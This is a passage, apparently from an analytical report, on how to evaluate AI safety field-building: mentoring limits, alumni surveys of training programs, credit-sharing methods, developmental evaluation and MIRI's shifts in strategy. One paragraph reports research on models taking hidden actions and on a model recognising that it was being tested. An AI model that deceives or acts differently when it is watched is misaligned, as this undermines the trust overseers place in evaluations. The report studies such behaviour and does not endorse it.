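| Twice both | 80 | 120 | 80 | 170 |

Suppose there is enough money to hire 60 new researchers but only enough mentoring for 40. The number of newcomers is the smaller of these two limits, so 40 can join. Doubling the money changes nothing, because mentoring is the limit. Doubling the mentoring adds only 20 researchers, because money then becomes the limit. Increasing mentoring by half would add the same number, since it would provide places for all 60 hires.

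An evaluator who judged grants by their direct outputs would badly misjudge this field. Suppose a new donor pays the salaries of 20 of the 40 newcomers. The donor can truthfully report funding 20 researchers and everything they wrote, but other donors would have funded the same people, so the grant has added no researchers. A donor who prepared ten more people to mentor would have no papers to report but would have added 20 researchers.

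Direct outputs may even fall when a grant is working. If each newcomer takes up a quarter of a mentor's year, training 60 people instead of 40 takes five more researcher-years away from research. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* similarly argues that if everyone tried to multiply their impact by recruiting two others, nobody would be left to do the research.

The effect of departures also depends on who leaves. If developers hire ten more people, none of them mentors, the starting case ends at 120 instead of 130. If five of the ten are mentors who leave before taking anyone on, it ends at 110. AI companies can pay some employees millions of dollars, so independent groups have trouble keeping their best people. But people also move from developers to independent groups. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that METR's founder and several of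 its researchers came from leading developers. Someone who leaves an independent group for a developer's safety team is not necessarily lost to the field.

One objection to the model is that donors can buy mentoring, by paying researchers to supervise or hiring managers from other industries, but this seems to be slow in practice. One policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, while the job of helping to run it attracted only a few qualified people. 80,000 Hours also says that the field has many early-career people and few experienced managers.

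Some evidence suggests that the shortage comes later than the model assumes. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organizations, estimate that programs will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026. If a fifth of the 600 technical researchers each took two newcomers, there would be only 240 places. Mentors must be supervising more people for shorter periods, or coming from outside the organizations counted in the 600. The fellows then need jobs, and some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, only a few of whom employers consider suitable.

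If supervision is the main limit, the next headcount should show the number of researchers growing much more slowly in 2026 than funding, which Manifund expects to more than triple. Slower growth would not be conclusive, because donors also pay for computing and advocacy. An evaluator could get better evidence by asking research groups how many suitable applicants they turned away, and whether this was for lack of money or lack of supervisors.

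### Credibility that the field gives itself

A field can become credible because outsiders have checked its results or because its members trust one another, and in either case it may attract funding and recruits.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, safety research and prize competitions to understand how the AI safety community sustains itself. They concluded that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might meet the field's ideas in a campus group, follow its career advice into an AI company, read its forums to keep up with research, and then help shape what companies and officials think. A summary of the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* more harshly describes a community propped up by its own "spiral of reproduced urgency".

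This account explains how a belief could spread whether or not it was true, but it doesn't establish that the field's beliefs are false. Medicine also recruits students, trains them in its own methods and places them in government. How worrying the loop is depends on whether anything in it would stop a bad idea.

Agreement among reviewers is much stronger evidence when they judge independently. Suppose five reviewers each judge claims correctly 70 percent of the time, and all five endorse a claim that started at even odds. The claim is about 99 percent likely to be true if they judged it independently, but only 70 percent likely if four of them trusted the first. A donor who sees five respected people agree can't tell these cases apart without knowing how they reached their opinions.

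In AI safety, funding, talent and credibility may well have influenced one another. Transformer describes a field whose researchers and funders share offices, friends and partners in a few cities, and whose members often publish on their own forums before or instead of going through peer review. One of its examples is the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior through its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks called this enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Academics in language processing complained that newcomers were rediscovering existing methods. Some of those academics took up the subject anyway, because students wanted advisors and funders wanted people to fund. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from part of its own interpretability work, so an influential group can still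 change course.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, audit or external test of its central claim. With a sample this small, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28 percent. The measure is also unfair to new papers, since others have had little time to replicate them. Checking what had happened to the same claims two years later would be fairer.

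Defenders of the field's habits say that speed matters more. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, and by then developers may have released a better model. Mainstream venues are not neutral either. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes two scholars who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer science publications can say. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so its criticism comes from the same small circle, though this also suggests that the circle will pay for criticism.

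A donor could test whether credibility is a good guide to where the next grant should go by paying people with no ties to the field to replicate 20 influential results. If the results that attracted the most money held up no better than the rest, credibility would be a poor guide.

### Whether a larger field has meant safer systems

The best evidence that AI safety has made progress comes from individual methods. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that a new kind of training had reduced hidden actions by models about thirtyfold without eliminating them. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic helped audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found signs that the model thought it was being tested in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1 percent of real use. This finding is useful, but it is also a reason to trust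 test results less, including those that seem to show progress.

The attack on Hugging Face and the breaches by Anthropic's models suggest the opposite, since they happened when the field was probably larger than ever. But AI progress both attracts people to safety research and makes models more dangerous, so the field and the danger would grow together even if the research were working well. 80,000 Hours also says that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both money and staff, which would make safety a shrinking share of the industry.

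Growth in AI safety may also have done some harm. Open Philanthropy's largest grant in 2017 was $30 million to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT and intensified competition among developers. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think the field's effect so far has been mostly negative, partly because it drew attention to AI's economic potential. OpenAI would probably have found the money elsewhere, but it is hard to count the grant as growth in AI safety without also counting what the company did next.

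Comparing developers would be more informative than comparing years. An evaluator could take models of similar ability from companies with large and small safety teams and run tests on them that none of the companies had seen. Companies with large teams may be more careful in other ways, so a difference would be weak evidence that the teams caused it. If there were no difference, donors would have a reason to ask what the extra researchers had contributed.

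## Movement of people as a route to impact

When researchers change jobs, they can spread research to places where nobody has read the papers, because they bring their skills, standards and contacts with them. Counting researchers is a poor way to measure what they change in a new job.

Of the things people bring to a new job, skills are the easiest to observe. People also bring standards, their sense of what is good enough. A tester who has seen models behave well only during tests will probably distrust a clean result in the next job too. Contacts let a newcomer find out quickly who has already tried something. Authority comes with the new post, but it determines how much the rest matters, since a head of safety may be able to stop a risky release that a junior engineer could only object to.

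Max Nadeau's career shows how personal contacts can lead to a role in funding decisions. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes how Nadeau met someone at a 2022 retreat who offered him a teaching job at a Redwood Research bootcamp. He expected to stay for three days but stayed for six weeks. The job led to an internship, where he got to know a Coefficient Giving employee who later offered him a job. He now helps decide which technical safety research Coefficient Giving supports.

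Surveys of trainees capture only some of the effects of people's movement. In 2025 MATS, a fellowship that pairs trainees with experienced mentors, asked its alumni how it had helped them. Alumni named research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. The unsigned analysis of the survey concludes that people named skills less often than connections and credentials, which is true only if one adds the last three counts together. None of these answers concerns standards or authority. To learn about standards, an evaluator could ask a team how its testing changed in the year after a newcomer arrived, and who suggested each change.

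### From MATS to Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn took part in MATS in early 2023 and then started Apollo Research. The Coefficient Giving post tells his story in a lightly edited summary written by Claude. It mentions several influences besides MATS:

| When | Influence | What it probably supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk | A reason to work on the problem |
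| From 2015 | Study of cognitive science, computer science and machine learning | Technical skill |
| 2022 | A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund | Time to try safety research |
| Early 2023 | MATS | Time and colleagues to help him choose a problem |

During this period he concluded that deceptive models were the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for them. An evaluator would add the colleagues and donors who joined him afterwards, since he could not have built an organization without them.

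A comment on Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) quotes Hobbhahn as saying that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS." He is better placed than anyone to judge, but he can't observe what he would have done in 2023 without the program. He had already been preparing for this career for years and had paused his doctorate to pursue it.

Even if he is right, the claim is about an organization, and a funder cares more about the work. Other researchers might have built similar tests a year later. An evaluator could look for proposals for such tests from 2022 and 2023, and ask the people who wrote them whether they dropped the idea because Apollo was already doing it.

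His influence has also spread beyond Apollo. In June 2026 he gave talks about careers and finding jobs in AI safety to trainees at ARENA, a technical course in London. If one of them starts an organization in 2028, MATS will deserve a small part of the credit for that too.

### Coefficient Giving's career surveys

Individual histories like Hobbhahn's can't show which influences are common. Coefficient Giving ran two large surveys to find out, the first in 2020, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. For that survey, it invited 242 people who were doing or considering work on the long-term future, including AI safety. About 90 percent of them (217) answered, a high response rate for a questionnaire that took around three hours. Each respondent could keep $200 or give it to charity.

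Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that the team had thought a few efforts might have had more than 100 times the impact of the rest, but the survey answers suggested a flatter distribution. On the survey's main measure, the best of 34 listed influences scored about 40 times as high as the worst. When respondents named their few largest influences, about 40 percent of the credit went to organizations, 30 percent to conversations with particular people, and 15 percent to books and other writing.

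The 329 respondents to the 2023 survey were asked to name their top four influences without a list to choose from, and 60 percent named a program or organization that the funder's capacity-building team was supporting. Respondents named university groups most often (25 percent), followed by 80,000 Hours (20 percent) and effective altruism conferences (12 percent). Only six people named MATS, but it was less than two years old.

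These results are good evidence of what people in the field remember as important, but much weaker evidence of what the programs caused, for three reasons.

First, the surveys reached people who were already in the field or likely to enter it. The funder and its advisers had picked the 2020 invitees because their careers looked valuable, and some of the advisers worked at organizations on the list. Rose acknowledges that the data mainly cover success stories. The 82 people who credited university groups in 2023 might have come from groups with a thousand members or a hundred thousand.

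Memory is another problem, because people's answers depend on whether they are prompted. Open Philanthropy notes that it ranked first or second among the 34 influences when the survey showed people a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. In a sample of 50 respondents, about 20 percent contradicted themselves by choosing a top influence from the list over one they had earlier named unprompted. The 60 percent figure comes from an unprompted question, so it avoids some of this bias.

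Finally, a funder was judging its own grants. The 2020 survey was not anonymous to the people running it, and many respondents could expect to need funding from them someday. The funder also gave each respondent a secret weight based on the expected value of their career. OpenAI scored well partly because its employees got high weights and credited their employer.

Another weakness of the 60 percent figure is that it depends on how many programs the funder supports. If one funder supports nearly every program in a field, almost anyone who names a program will name one of that funder's grantees. The figure would rise if the funder gave a small grant to each remaining program, even if the money changed nothing. To claim credit for the careers, the funder would have to show what its grantees did with the money that they couldn't have done otherwise.

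### What alumni do after training

Training programs publish their own figures, of very uneven quality. The most useful come from MATS, from ARENA and from BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*:

| Program | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four rounds (surveyed 2024) | 72 people, 46% of alumni | 78% doing alignment work |
| MATS, all rounds (surveyed 2025) | 123 people, no response rate given | At least 83% at an AI safety organization in each cohort from the fourth round on |
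| ARENA's eighth course (June 2026) | All 26 who finished | 6 had full-time AI safety jobs to go to |
| BlueDot's 2022 course (followed up 2024) | Online search for all 342 participants, plus a survey with no response rate given | 123 working in AI safety, up from 18 |

Given the first MATS survey result, the true share of alumni doing alignment work could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of those who didn't respond were doing it, to 90 percent, if all of them were. MATS now tells applicants that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety, without giving a response rate beside the claim. The 2025 figures also look doubtful. In them, 94 percent of the latest cohort are at an AI safety organization and 100 percent are at a leading AI developer, so the categories must overlap or contain errors.

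ARENA had a much higher response rate, but all six people with jobs had their offers before the course began, so those jobs are not evidence that the course got anyone hired. Six more were in hiring processes, two of which came about through being at ARENA or its shared office. Eight of the 26 had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships. On its own, the figure "12 of 26 hired or interviewing" would greatly overstate the course's effect, and ARENA deserves credit for publishing the details that show this.

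BlueDot Impact also separates people it recruited from people it only helped. Of the 105 additional alumni in AI safety, 85 already wanted to enter the field when they applied. The other 20 had not expressed that interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. The course cost £440 per participant, which works out to about £1,400 for each of the 105, or about £7,500 for each of the 20.

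Even the 20 may be too many, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and some people with no interest in AI safety that January would have become interested anyway. But giving the course no credit for the 85 would ignore anyone it helped find a suitable job a year sooner. BlueDot's newer claim, that 25 percent of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, is less useful because it doesn't define such a role.

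Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked 17 training programs. Only two published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none published a comparison group. She points out that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the job. Alumni surveys provide weak evidence on the first condition and none on the second.

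### Why credit does not add up

Different programs often claim the same people. In a 2022 survey of its users, 80,000 Hours found that 61 percent considered it the most influential resource for their career plans. 59 percent said the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, had also influenced them. If each organization counted everyone it influenced, the total would exceed the number of people influenced.

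When a researcher has attended two programs, the counterfactual test can't divide the credit between them, just as it can't divide credit among the causes of the safety policies. Their combined credit is zero careers if either program alone would have been enough, and two if both were necessary.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides credit so that it always adds up correctly. Imagine the programs arriving one at a time in random order. Each gets credit for whatever changes when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For program *i* among *n* programs, the formula is

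φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* runs over every group of the other programs, |*S*| is the number of programs in the group, and *v* is what a group achieves by itself.

If either program is enough on its own, the first to arrive gets all the credit. If both are necessary, the second to arrive gets it. Each program comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets half the credit in both cases.

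This prevents two programs from reporting two new researchers when there is only one, and it gives identical credit to programs that play identical roles. But it doesn't determine which programs a funder should pay for. Suppose the researcher's career is worth $100,000 to a funder and each program costs $40,000. Each program's half of the credit is worth $50,000, so both look like good value. If both programs are necessary, the funder should pay for both, spending $80,000 to get $100,000 of value. If either is enough on its own, spending another $40,000 on the second adds nothing.

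Each program's credit also depends on whom the evaluator includes. Suppose again that either program is enough, but that the evaluator includes the researcher as a third party whose own effort is necessary. The researcher is decisive unless he or she arrives first, and so gets two-thirds of the credit, while each program gets one-sixth. Including the researcher therefore cuts each program's credit by two-thirds. An evaluator could reasonably add parents and teachers too.

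In real cases, the formula also requires information that nobody has, because it needs a value for every combination of programs. The 34 influences in the 2020 survey have about 17 billion combinations. The survey team instead split credit by judgment, usually equally. If a respondent named coaching from 80,000 Hours, half the credit went to the organization and half to the coach.

### The Center for AI Safety's linear model

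In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a quantitative model of field-building programs, several of which it had run itself. The model covered student programs as well as workshops and competitions for professional researchers. It estimates how much safety research participants will do with the program and without it, then adjusts for their ability and for the relevance of their topics. The result is measured in "quality-adjusted research years", which the user can divide by the program's cost.

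This is a logic model with numbers on the arrows, so anyone who thinks the Center overestimated students' chances of becoming researchers can substitute another figure and see how the result changes. It also includes a counterfactual for each participant, which most alumni reports don't.

A model that follows a program's participants leaves out much of their effect on other people, and this omission can matter a lot. Suppose a program with 100 participants adds five safety researchers, who each do ten years of average work. The model would count this as 50 research years.

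**Displacement.** If equally good people would have filled the jobs for half of those 50 years, and they do no safety research when they aren't hired, the program has added only 25 years of safety research.

**Moves into capability work.** Suppose the program also leads two participants to spend ten years each making AI systems more powerful. How much to subtract for this is an unresolved dispute. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone from MATS guesses that a typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 capability researchers, which would reduce the total by only 0.2. If a year of capability work undoes two years of safety research, the loss is 40 and the program has done more harm than good.

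If one participant later founds an organization that produces another 40 years of research, the total rises to about 65 years on the optimistic view of capability work, or 25 on the pessimistic one.

The number of people who move into capability work is uncertain. In the 2024 MATS survey, alumni employed in alignment outnumbered those in capability work by 35 to one. The person from MATS cites newer career data that put the ratio at eight to one. Either more alumni have moved since, or those who had moved were less likely to answer the survey. The labels are also hard to apply. MATS reports that one of the alumni who chose "AI capabilities" described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".

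Some critics count the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the results of efforts to recruit people to work on AI risk, which would probably outweigh any number of good placements. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker replies that anyone who counts the companies must also count the wider movement concerned with catastrophic risks, without which the world might have faced the same technology less prepared. It is fair to count both, but the reply depends on a guess about how much later the technology would otherwise have arrived, which neither side can check.

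A complete model would also subtract the value of what participants would have done in other careers. A commenter on *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* complains that 80,000 Hours persuaded friends to leave very promising paths for AI safety. A model that omits this subtraction counts a doctor's move from public health to AI policy as a gain, regardless of the loss to patients.

### Comparing near misses

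Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design as a better way to estimate a program's effect on its participants. Most programs score their applicants and reject the great majority. Applicants just above the cutoff are probably much like those just below it, so a later difference between the two groups is likely an effect of the program.

This approach depends on scores being noisy near the cutoff, and some evidence suggests they are. When a senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior researchers and later rated them again, the average hardly changed, but individual ratings moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

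A program could do the study in four steps:

1. Choose an outcome in advance, such as full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the decision.
2. Take the applicants just above and just below the cutoff from an earlier round.
3. Have someone who doesn't know who was accepted look up their jobs on public profiles.
4. Compare the groups, allowing for any remaining effect of the score itself.

Programs would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use the scores this way, but they would not have to change how they select applicants.

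At MATS, finding the right cutoff takes some care. For its summer 2026 round, MATS used a composite score to shortlist about 600 applicants for technical research, but mentors then ranked them and decided who got offers. Applicants just above or below the shortlist cutoff probably had little chance of an offer, so it would be better to compare the last people on each mentor's list who got offers with the first who didn't.

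Small samples are a bigger obstacle. Suppose 30 applicants were narrowly accepted and 30 narrowly rejected, and 18 months later 70 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second work in AI safety. The difference is 20 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −4 to 44. With 120 people in each group, it would run from 8 to 32. Most programs accept far fewer than 120 people, so they would have to pool their data.

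None of the 17 programs had published such a study. The nearest example Thomas-Walters found was a 2024 study of effective altruism conferences, which compared attendees with other people over time but didn't use admission decisions. Researchers in other fields have used the design. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) found that narrow winners of early-career grants in the Netherlands raised more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018) found that cash and office space alone had no clear effect on new firms in a Chilean start-up program, but combining them with business training did. MATS could use a similar result to decide whether to spend additional money on stipends or on mentors.

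Some people who run AI safety programs object that the design focuses on the wrong applicants. One said that his program exists mainly for its top three participants, who may matter more than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters replies that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, and a study of near misses can't resolve the disagreement because its result applies to people near the cutoff. The result is more useful for deciding whether to admit ten more people than whether to close the program.

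Rejected applicants may also join another program. If either program would have been enough to bring a researcher into the field, the study will find no effect for the first, even though closing both would lose that researcher. The result therefore measures what one program adds while the others exist. A funder of that program needs to know this, but it would be a poor guide to whether such training is worth funding at all.

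Displacement can make the effect look larger than it is. Suppose a narrowly accepted applicant and a narrowly rejected one later compete for the same job, and the fellowship tips the decision. The comparison will show one success and one failure, although one of them would have had the job even without the fellowship. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they fill a post, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. If they usually had someone equally good, the program may have saved them time, but it added few researchers.

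## Developmental evaluation for research organizations whose agendas change

A study of near misses needs an outcome chosen in advance. This suits a training program, whose goal usually stays the same throughout the study. A research organization may abandon its original goal before the study ends, and an evaluator using the original list of outcomes will then measure things that nobody is still trying to achieve. Developmental evaluation is a method for organizations like this. The evaluator works alongside the team as its plans change and supplies evidence for its decisions.

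Michael Quinn Patton, a former president of the American Evaluation Association, founded developmental evaluation and described it at length in a 2011 book. It is for teams still working out what to do, such as one that isn't yet sure it should be running an AI safety course. Patton distinguishes it from formative evaluation, which helps a team improve a program whose design is settled, and from summative evaluation, which judges whether a program worked, usually once it has finished. A formative evaluator of the course might sit in on lessons and suggest better exercises, while a summative evaluator might judge after three years whether it had been worth its cost.

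### What the evaluator does each week

DEPA-MERL's *Advancing the Use of Developmental Evaluation* (2020), a comparison of three trials at the American aid agency USAID, describes how a developmental evaluator works with a team. The evaluator attends the team's meetings, receives its emails, and records what it decides and how. When the team faces a choice, the evaluator gathers evidence quickly, often from interviews or a workshop. The evaluators in these trials then wrote an "options memo", which set out the findings, the possible changes, and the resources each change would need. After the team had decided, they checked whether it had done what it agreed to do. One evaluator said that collecting data and sharing findings was only 10% of the job.

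Suppose an alignment group is thinking of dropping its work on detecting deception. On Monday the evaluator asks the researchers what result would persuade them to continue. By Wednesday the evaluator has called three engineers at AI developers to find out whether they would use a detector. The team gets a two-page memo on Thursday and decides on Friday. The evaluator records the decision, the reasons and any disagreement, whereas a final report written two years later would probably contain only the decision.

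### USAID's pilots

A consortium called DEPA-MERL ran USAID's pilots. The William Davidson Institute at the University of Michigan, one of its members, studied them and gives their settings and dates:

| Setting | Dates | Evaluator's position |
|---|---|---|
| Family Care First, a program in Cambodia to help more children live in families | 2016–2018 | Full time with the program |
| Global Development Lab, Washington | 2017–2018 | Full time, shared among several teams |
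| Bureau for Food Security, Washington | 2018–2019 | Never properly joined a team |
| Digital Strategy, a plan for USAID's use of technology | 2020–2021 | Remote because of the pandemic |

In Cambodia, the evaluator updated a log of new developments every month. DEPA-MERL's *A Study of the Family Care First in Cambodia Developmental Evaluation* (2018) credits him with documenting problems that people already knew about and raising them with the program's leaders. USAID later changed the roles of the two organizations that ran the program and combined the work under one of them. Social Impact's *Reframing Developmental Evaluation Cost Concerns* reports that a speaker at a USAID webinar said this had saved substantial resources, even after the cost of the evaluation, but it doesn't give a figure.

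The evaluator at the Global Development Lab helped one team plan how its work would continue after the team dissolved. DEPA-MERL's *A Study of the Sustained Uptake Developmental Evaluation* (2019) reports that what people knew changed throughout her 22 months there, but strategy changed only after about a year. A funder who paid for six months of evaluation would probably have missed the changes in strategy.

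Across these two pilots, the Michigan team used outcome harvesting to collect 39 outcomes. In the short term, 28 were positive, two were negative, and nine were mixed. The total is generous because the team counted the evaluation's own products as outcomes, which Wilson-Grau's definition would exclude. In Washington, the team asked witnesses about 16 outcomes. The witnesses fully confirmed ten and partly confirmed six. The evaluator had helped choose the witnesses, so this check has the same weakness as Oxfam Novib's.

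Participants liked the method. In the survey, 25 of 26 people (96 percent) wanted developmental evaluation to continue at their own organization, seven of them with changes, and 22 (85 percent) would recommend it to other organizations. The summary of the comparison overstates the share who would recommend it, giving it as 96 percent. The evaluators picked the 49 people who received the survey, and 19 of them didn't respond. About half of those who responded didn't know whether the method was cost-effective.

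Developmental evaluation is certainly expensive. Social Impact reports that of the 14 developmental evaluations USAID ran between 2010 and 2020, four cost over $1 million, seven cost between $500,000 and $1 million, and three cost less. One of the least expensive used a part-time evaluator for three years. Social Impact led the consortium and sells such evaluations, so it has an interest in making the costs look reasonable, but its figures would still worry most small research groups. Sharing an evaluator would save money, but each group would get less attention. A member of one Washington team said the evaluator gave the team less attention as she took on more teams.

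The Bureau for Food Security pilot failed almost completely. The bureau was about to merge into a larger one and wanted advice on managing its knowledge. Baylor, Fatehi and Esper (2020) describe what went wrong in *Key Lessons from an Attempted Developmental Evaluation Pilot*. A government shutdown and a slow security clearance kept the evaluator out of the building for four and a half months, so she worked in a café, where she could hardly ask staff sensitive questions. Nobody had decided which team she would join. Staff with the authority to make decisions kept leaving, and the two sides never agreed on what she should evaluate.

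Patton responded that such an organization needs to clarify its purpose before it brings in an evaluator. That is sensible, but it considerably narrows the range of organizations the method suits. Developmental evaluation seems to require plans that are changing and leaders who are secure enough to change them.

### How MIRI's plans changed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, met both conditions in the early 2020s. It was one of the first organizations to work on alignment and is best known for formal mathematical research. There is no well-known case of an alignment organization using developmental evaluation, though a private or informal one would be easy to miss. But MIRI has published enough about its decisions to show what an evaluator might have recorded.

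The institute's chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, gives a history of its strategy. A dash means that he offers no explanation:

| Period | Main work | Expectation | Why it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Speeding up smarter-than-human AI | Greater intelligence would bring greater morality | Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong |
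| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning | – | – |
| From 2013 | Agent Foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and act | – | – |
| 2017 to 2020 | A new, engineering-heavy line of alignment research | A technical solution was more likely than an international agreement | Its leaders lost hope in this research |
| From 2023 | Policy and communications, with research third | Governments might agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI | |

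MIRI ran an engineering program between its work on mathematics and its move into politics. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that the program had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, supporting some research on a smaller scale, and debating with others in the field.

Its leaders then changed their minds for two reasons. They became more pessimistic about anyone finding a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. The public and officials were also more receptive than they had expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week, and the majority leader opened a Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

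MIRI made the change in 2023 and announced it in January 2024. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described public communication and policy change as MIRI's new top priority. By May, the goal was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (Duleba, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, 2024).

### What a fixed logic model would have scored

If a foundation had funded MIRI's engineering program in 2017, the foundation's logic model would have run from engineers to experiments, then to published methods, and then to developers who used them. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private, so the foundation would have found few published methods and no developers using them. By 2021 it would have recorded a failure.

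That verdict would have been right about the research program, since MIRI's own leaders agreed with it. The logic model would have been less useful for judging what MIRI did next, because it had no box for a Senate forum or a magazine article. The change of direction itself would also have counted against MIRI. A member of its communications staff wrote, in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion started by a user called Roko, that making the shift was much of the reason the institute had looked quieter in 2024.

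An evaluator inside MIRI could have seen the private results and recorded which ones had disappointed the researchers. This would have helped other groups considering a similar approach, who need to know whether it failed because of a basic flaw or for lack of time. The evaluator could also have filled in the dashes in the table while people still remembered the reasons. Bourgon wrote his account after all the decisions had been made, and Kurtz and Snowden warn that any path looks logical in hindsight.

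An entry for the 2023 decision might have looked like this. The first three rows use MIRI's published statements, and the last two are invented:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Put policy and communications ahead of research |
| Reasons | Less hope of a technical solution in time, and a better reception from officials and the public |
| Case against | MIRI's comparative advantage is in research, which could support safety standards |
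| Prediction | By the end of 2026, at least one major government will formally propose an international limit on training frontier models |
| Reason to reconsider | No government has done so, but developers have adopted standards that outside researchers wrote |

MIRI published a dissent with the update. The dissenter expected MIRI to achieve more over the next one to three years by influencing decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation. This prediction is unusually helpful because an evaluator could check it against the majority's.

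### Approving every change as learning

An evaluator who helps make a decision may find it hard to judge that decision later. The evaluator at the Global Development Lab helped carry out five of the 22 changes recorded there and carried out a sixth alone. She acknowledged that staying objective was difficult because her earlier findings and relationships influenced each new piece of work. Patton replied that evaluators should stay neutral about whether a change works, but that they "must have skin in the game".

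Learning for Sustainability's *Evaluation in complex settings* goes further, arguing that independence is a matter of perspective rather than distance, and that evaluation "helps legitimise change". The second claim is close to what critics fear. If the evaluator's job is to legitimise changes, every abandoned plan can be counted as a lesson rather than a failure.

If an evaluator approves almost every change of plan, approval is weak evidence that a change was justified. Suppose half of an organization's changes are justified. If the evaluator approves 95 percent of the justified changes and 90 percent of the others, approval raises the chance that a change was justified only from 50 to 51 percent. If a stricter evaluator approves 90 percent of the justified changes and 30 percent of the others, approval raises that chance to 75 percent.

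The pilots offer some evidence that embedded evaluators can be strict. More than once, an evaluator reported negative findings and a few people tried to discredit the evaluator instead of considering what to change. Social Impact's *The Tradeoffs of External Versus Internal Developmental Evaluation* adds that evaluators who report to the funder are more likely to share bad news, while those who report to the program get its data more easily and tend to suggest smaller changes. In alignment research, the funder would often be Coefficient Giving, and researchers might say very little in front of someone who reported to it.

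### Safeguards and their limits

The easiest safeguard is to write each entry in the decision log, including predictions, before the results are in, with a date that nobody can alter. The Cambodian log would not have been enough, because it recorded developments after they had happened. Logging predictions in advance stops people from quietly changing what they said they expected, but not from making predictions too vague to be contradicted or leaving out their most doubtful decisions.

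An outside reviewer can catch some of this by reading a random sample of entries each year and interviewing people who disagreed with the decisions. The sample should include occasions when the team considered a change and rejected it, since refusing to change can be as bad a mistake as changing too readily. But the reviewer depends on whatever the evaluator chose to write down. Qualified reviewers may also be friends or former colleagues of the people they are reviewing, and an organization may not show its private results to a real outsider.

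Stated reasons to stop are the hardest of the three to write well. Baylor and colleagues give reasons to stop the evaluation itself, such as failing to agree on its scope after several months and several attempts. Leaders of a research program might similarly agree in 2017 to close it if no experiment had succeeded by 2020. The risk is that the deadline falls just before a slow idea starts to work, so leaders will want the freedom to extend it. If they do, they should log who asked for the extension and what new evidence that person had.

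Such a rule would be especially hard to write for MIRI's current strategy. Bourgon wrote that its policy efforts seem "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. On that view, MIRI should expect years without an agreement, so they would give it little reason to change course. A useful rule would have to compare policy with the alternatives. MIRI could agree to return to research if other groups' technical work progressed faster than it had predicted, or if its campaign was driving researchers out of the field, as one commenter on the update feared. MIRI had about two years of reserves at the end of 2024 (MIRI, 2024), which makes the end of 2026 a natural time to check.

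## Adaptive management and problem-driven iteration as research strategy

An embedded evaluator can record why an organization such as MIRI changed its plans, but its leaders still have to decide what to try next. Adaptive management is a method for making that decision, in which managers treat each policy as an experiment, observe the results and revise the policy. Ecologists including C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed it in the 1970s for managing fisheries and wildlife. Fishery managers, for example, have to set catch limits long before anyone fully understands the fish population.

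### Policies as experiments

Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, break the method into six steps:

1. Agree on goals with the people affected.
2. List at least two options, one of which may be to do nothing.
3. Build models, or design an experiment, to interpret how the system responds.
4. Act.
5. Monitor the response, preferably at regular intervals.
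6. Adjust the policy.

*Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing* (Walters and Holling, 1990) distinguishes passive and active forms of the third step. A passive manager fits a single best model to the data so far and acts as if it were correct. An active manager keeps several rival models and chooses actions partly to learn which one is right.

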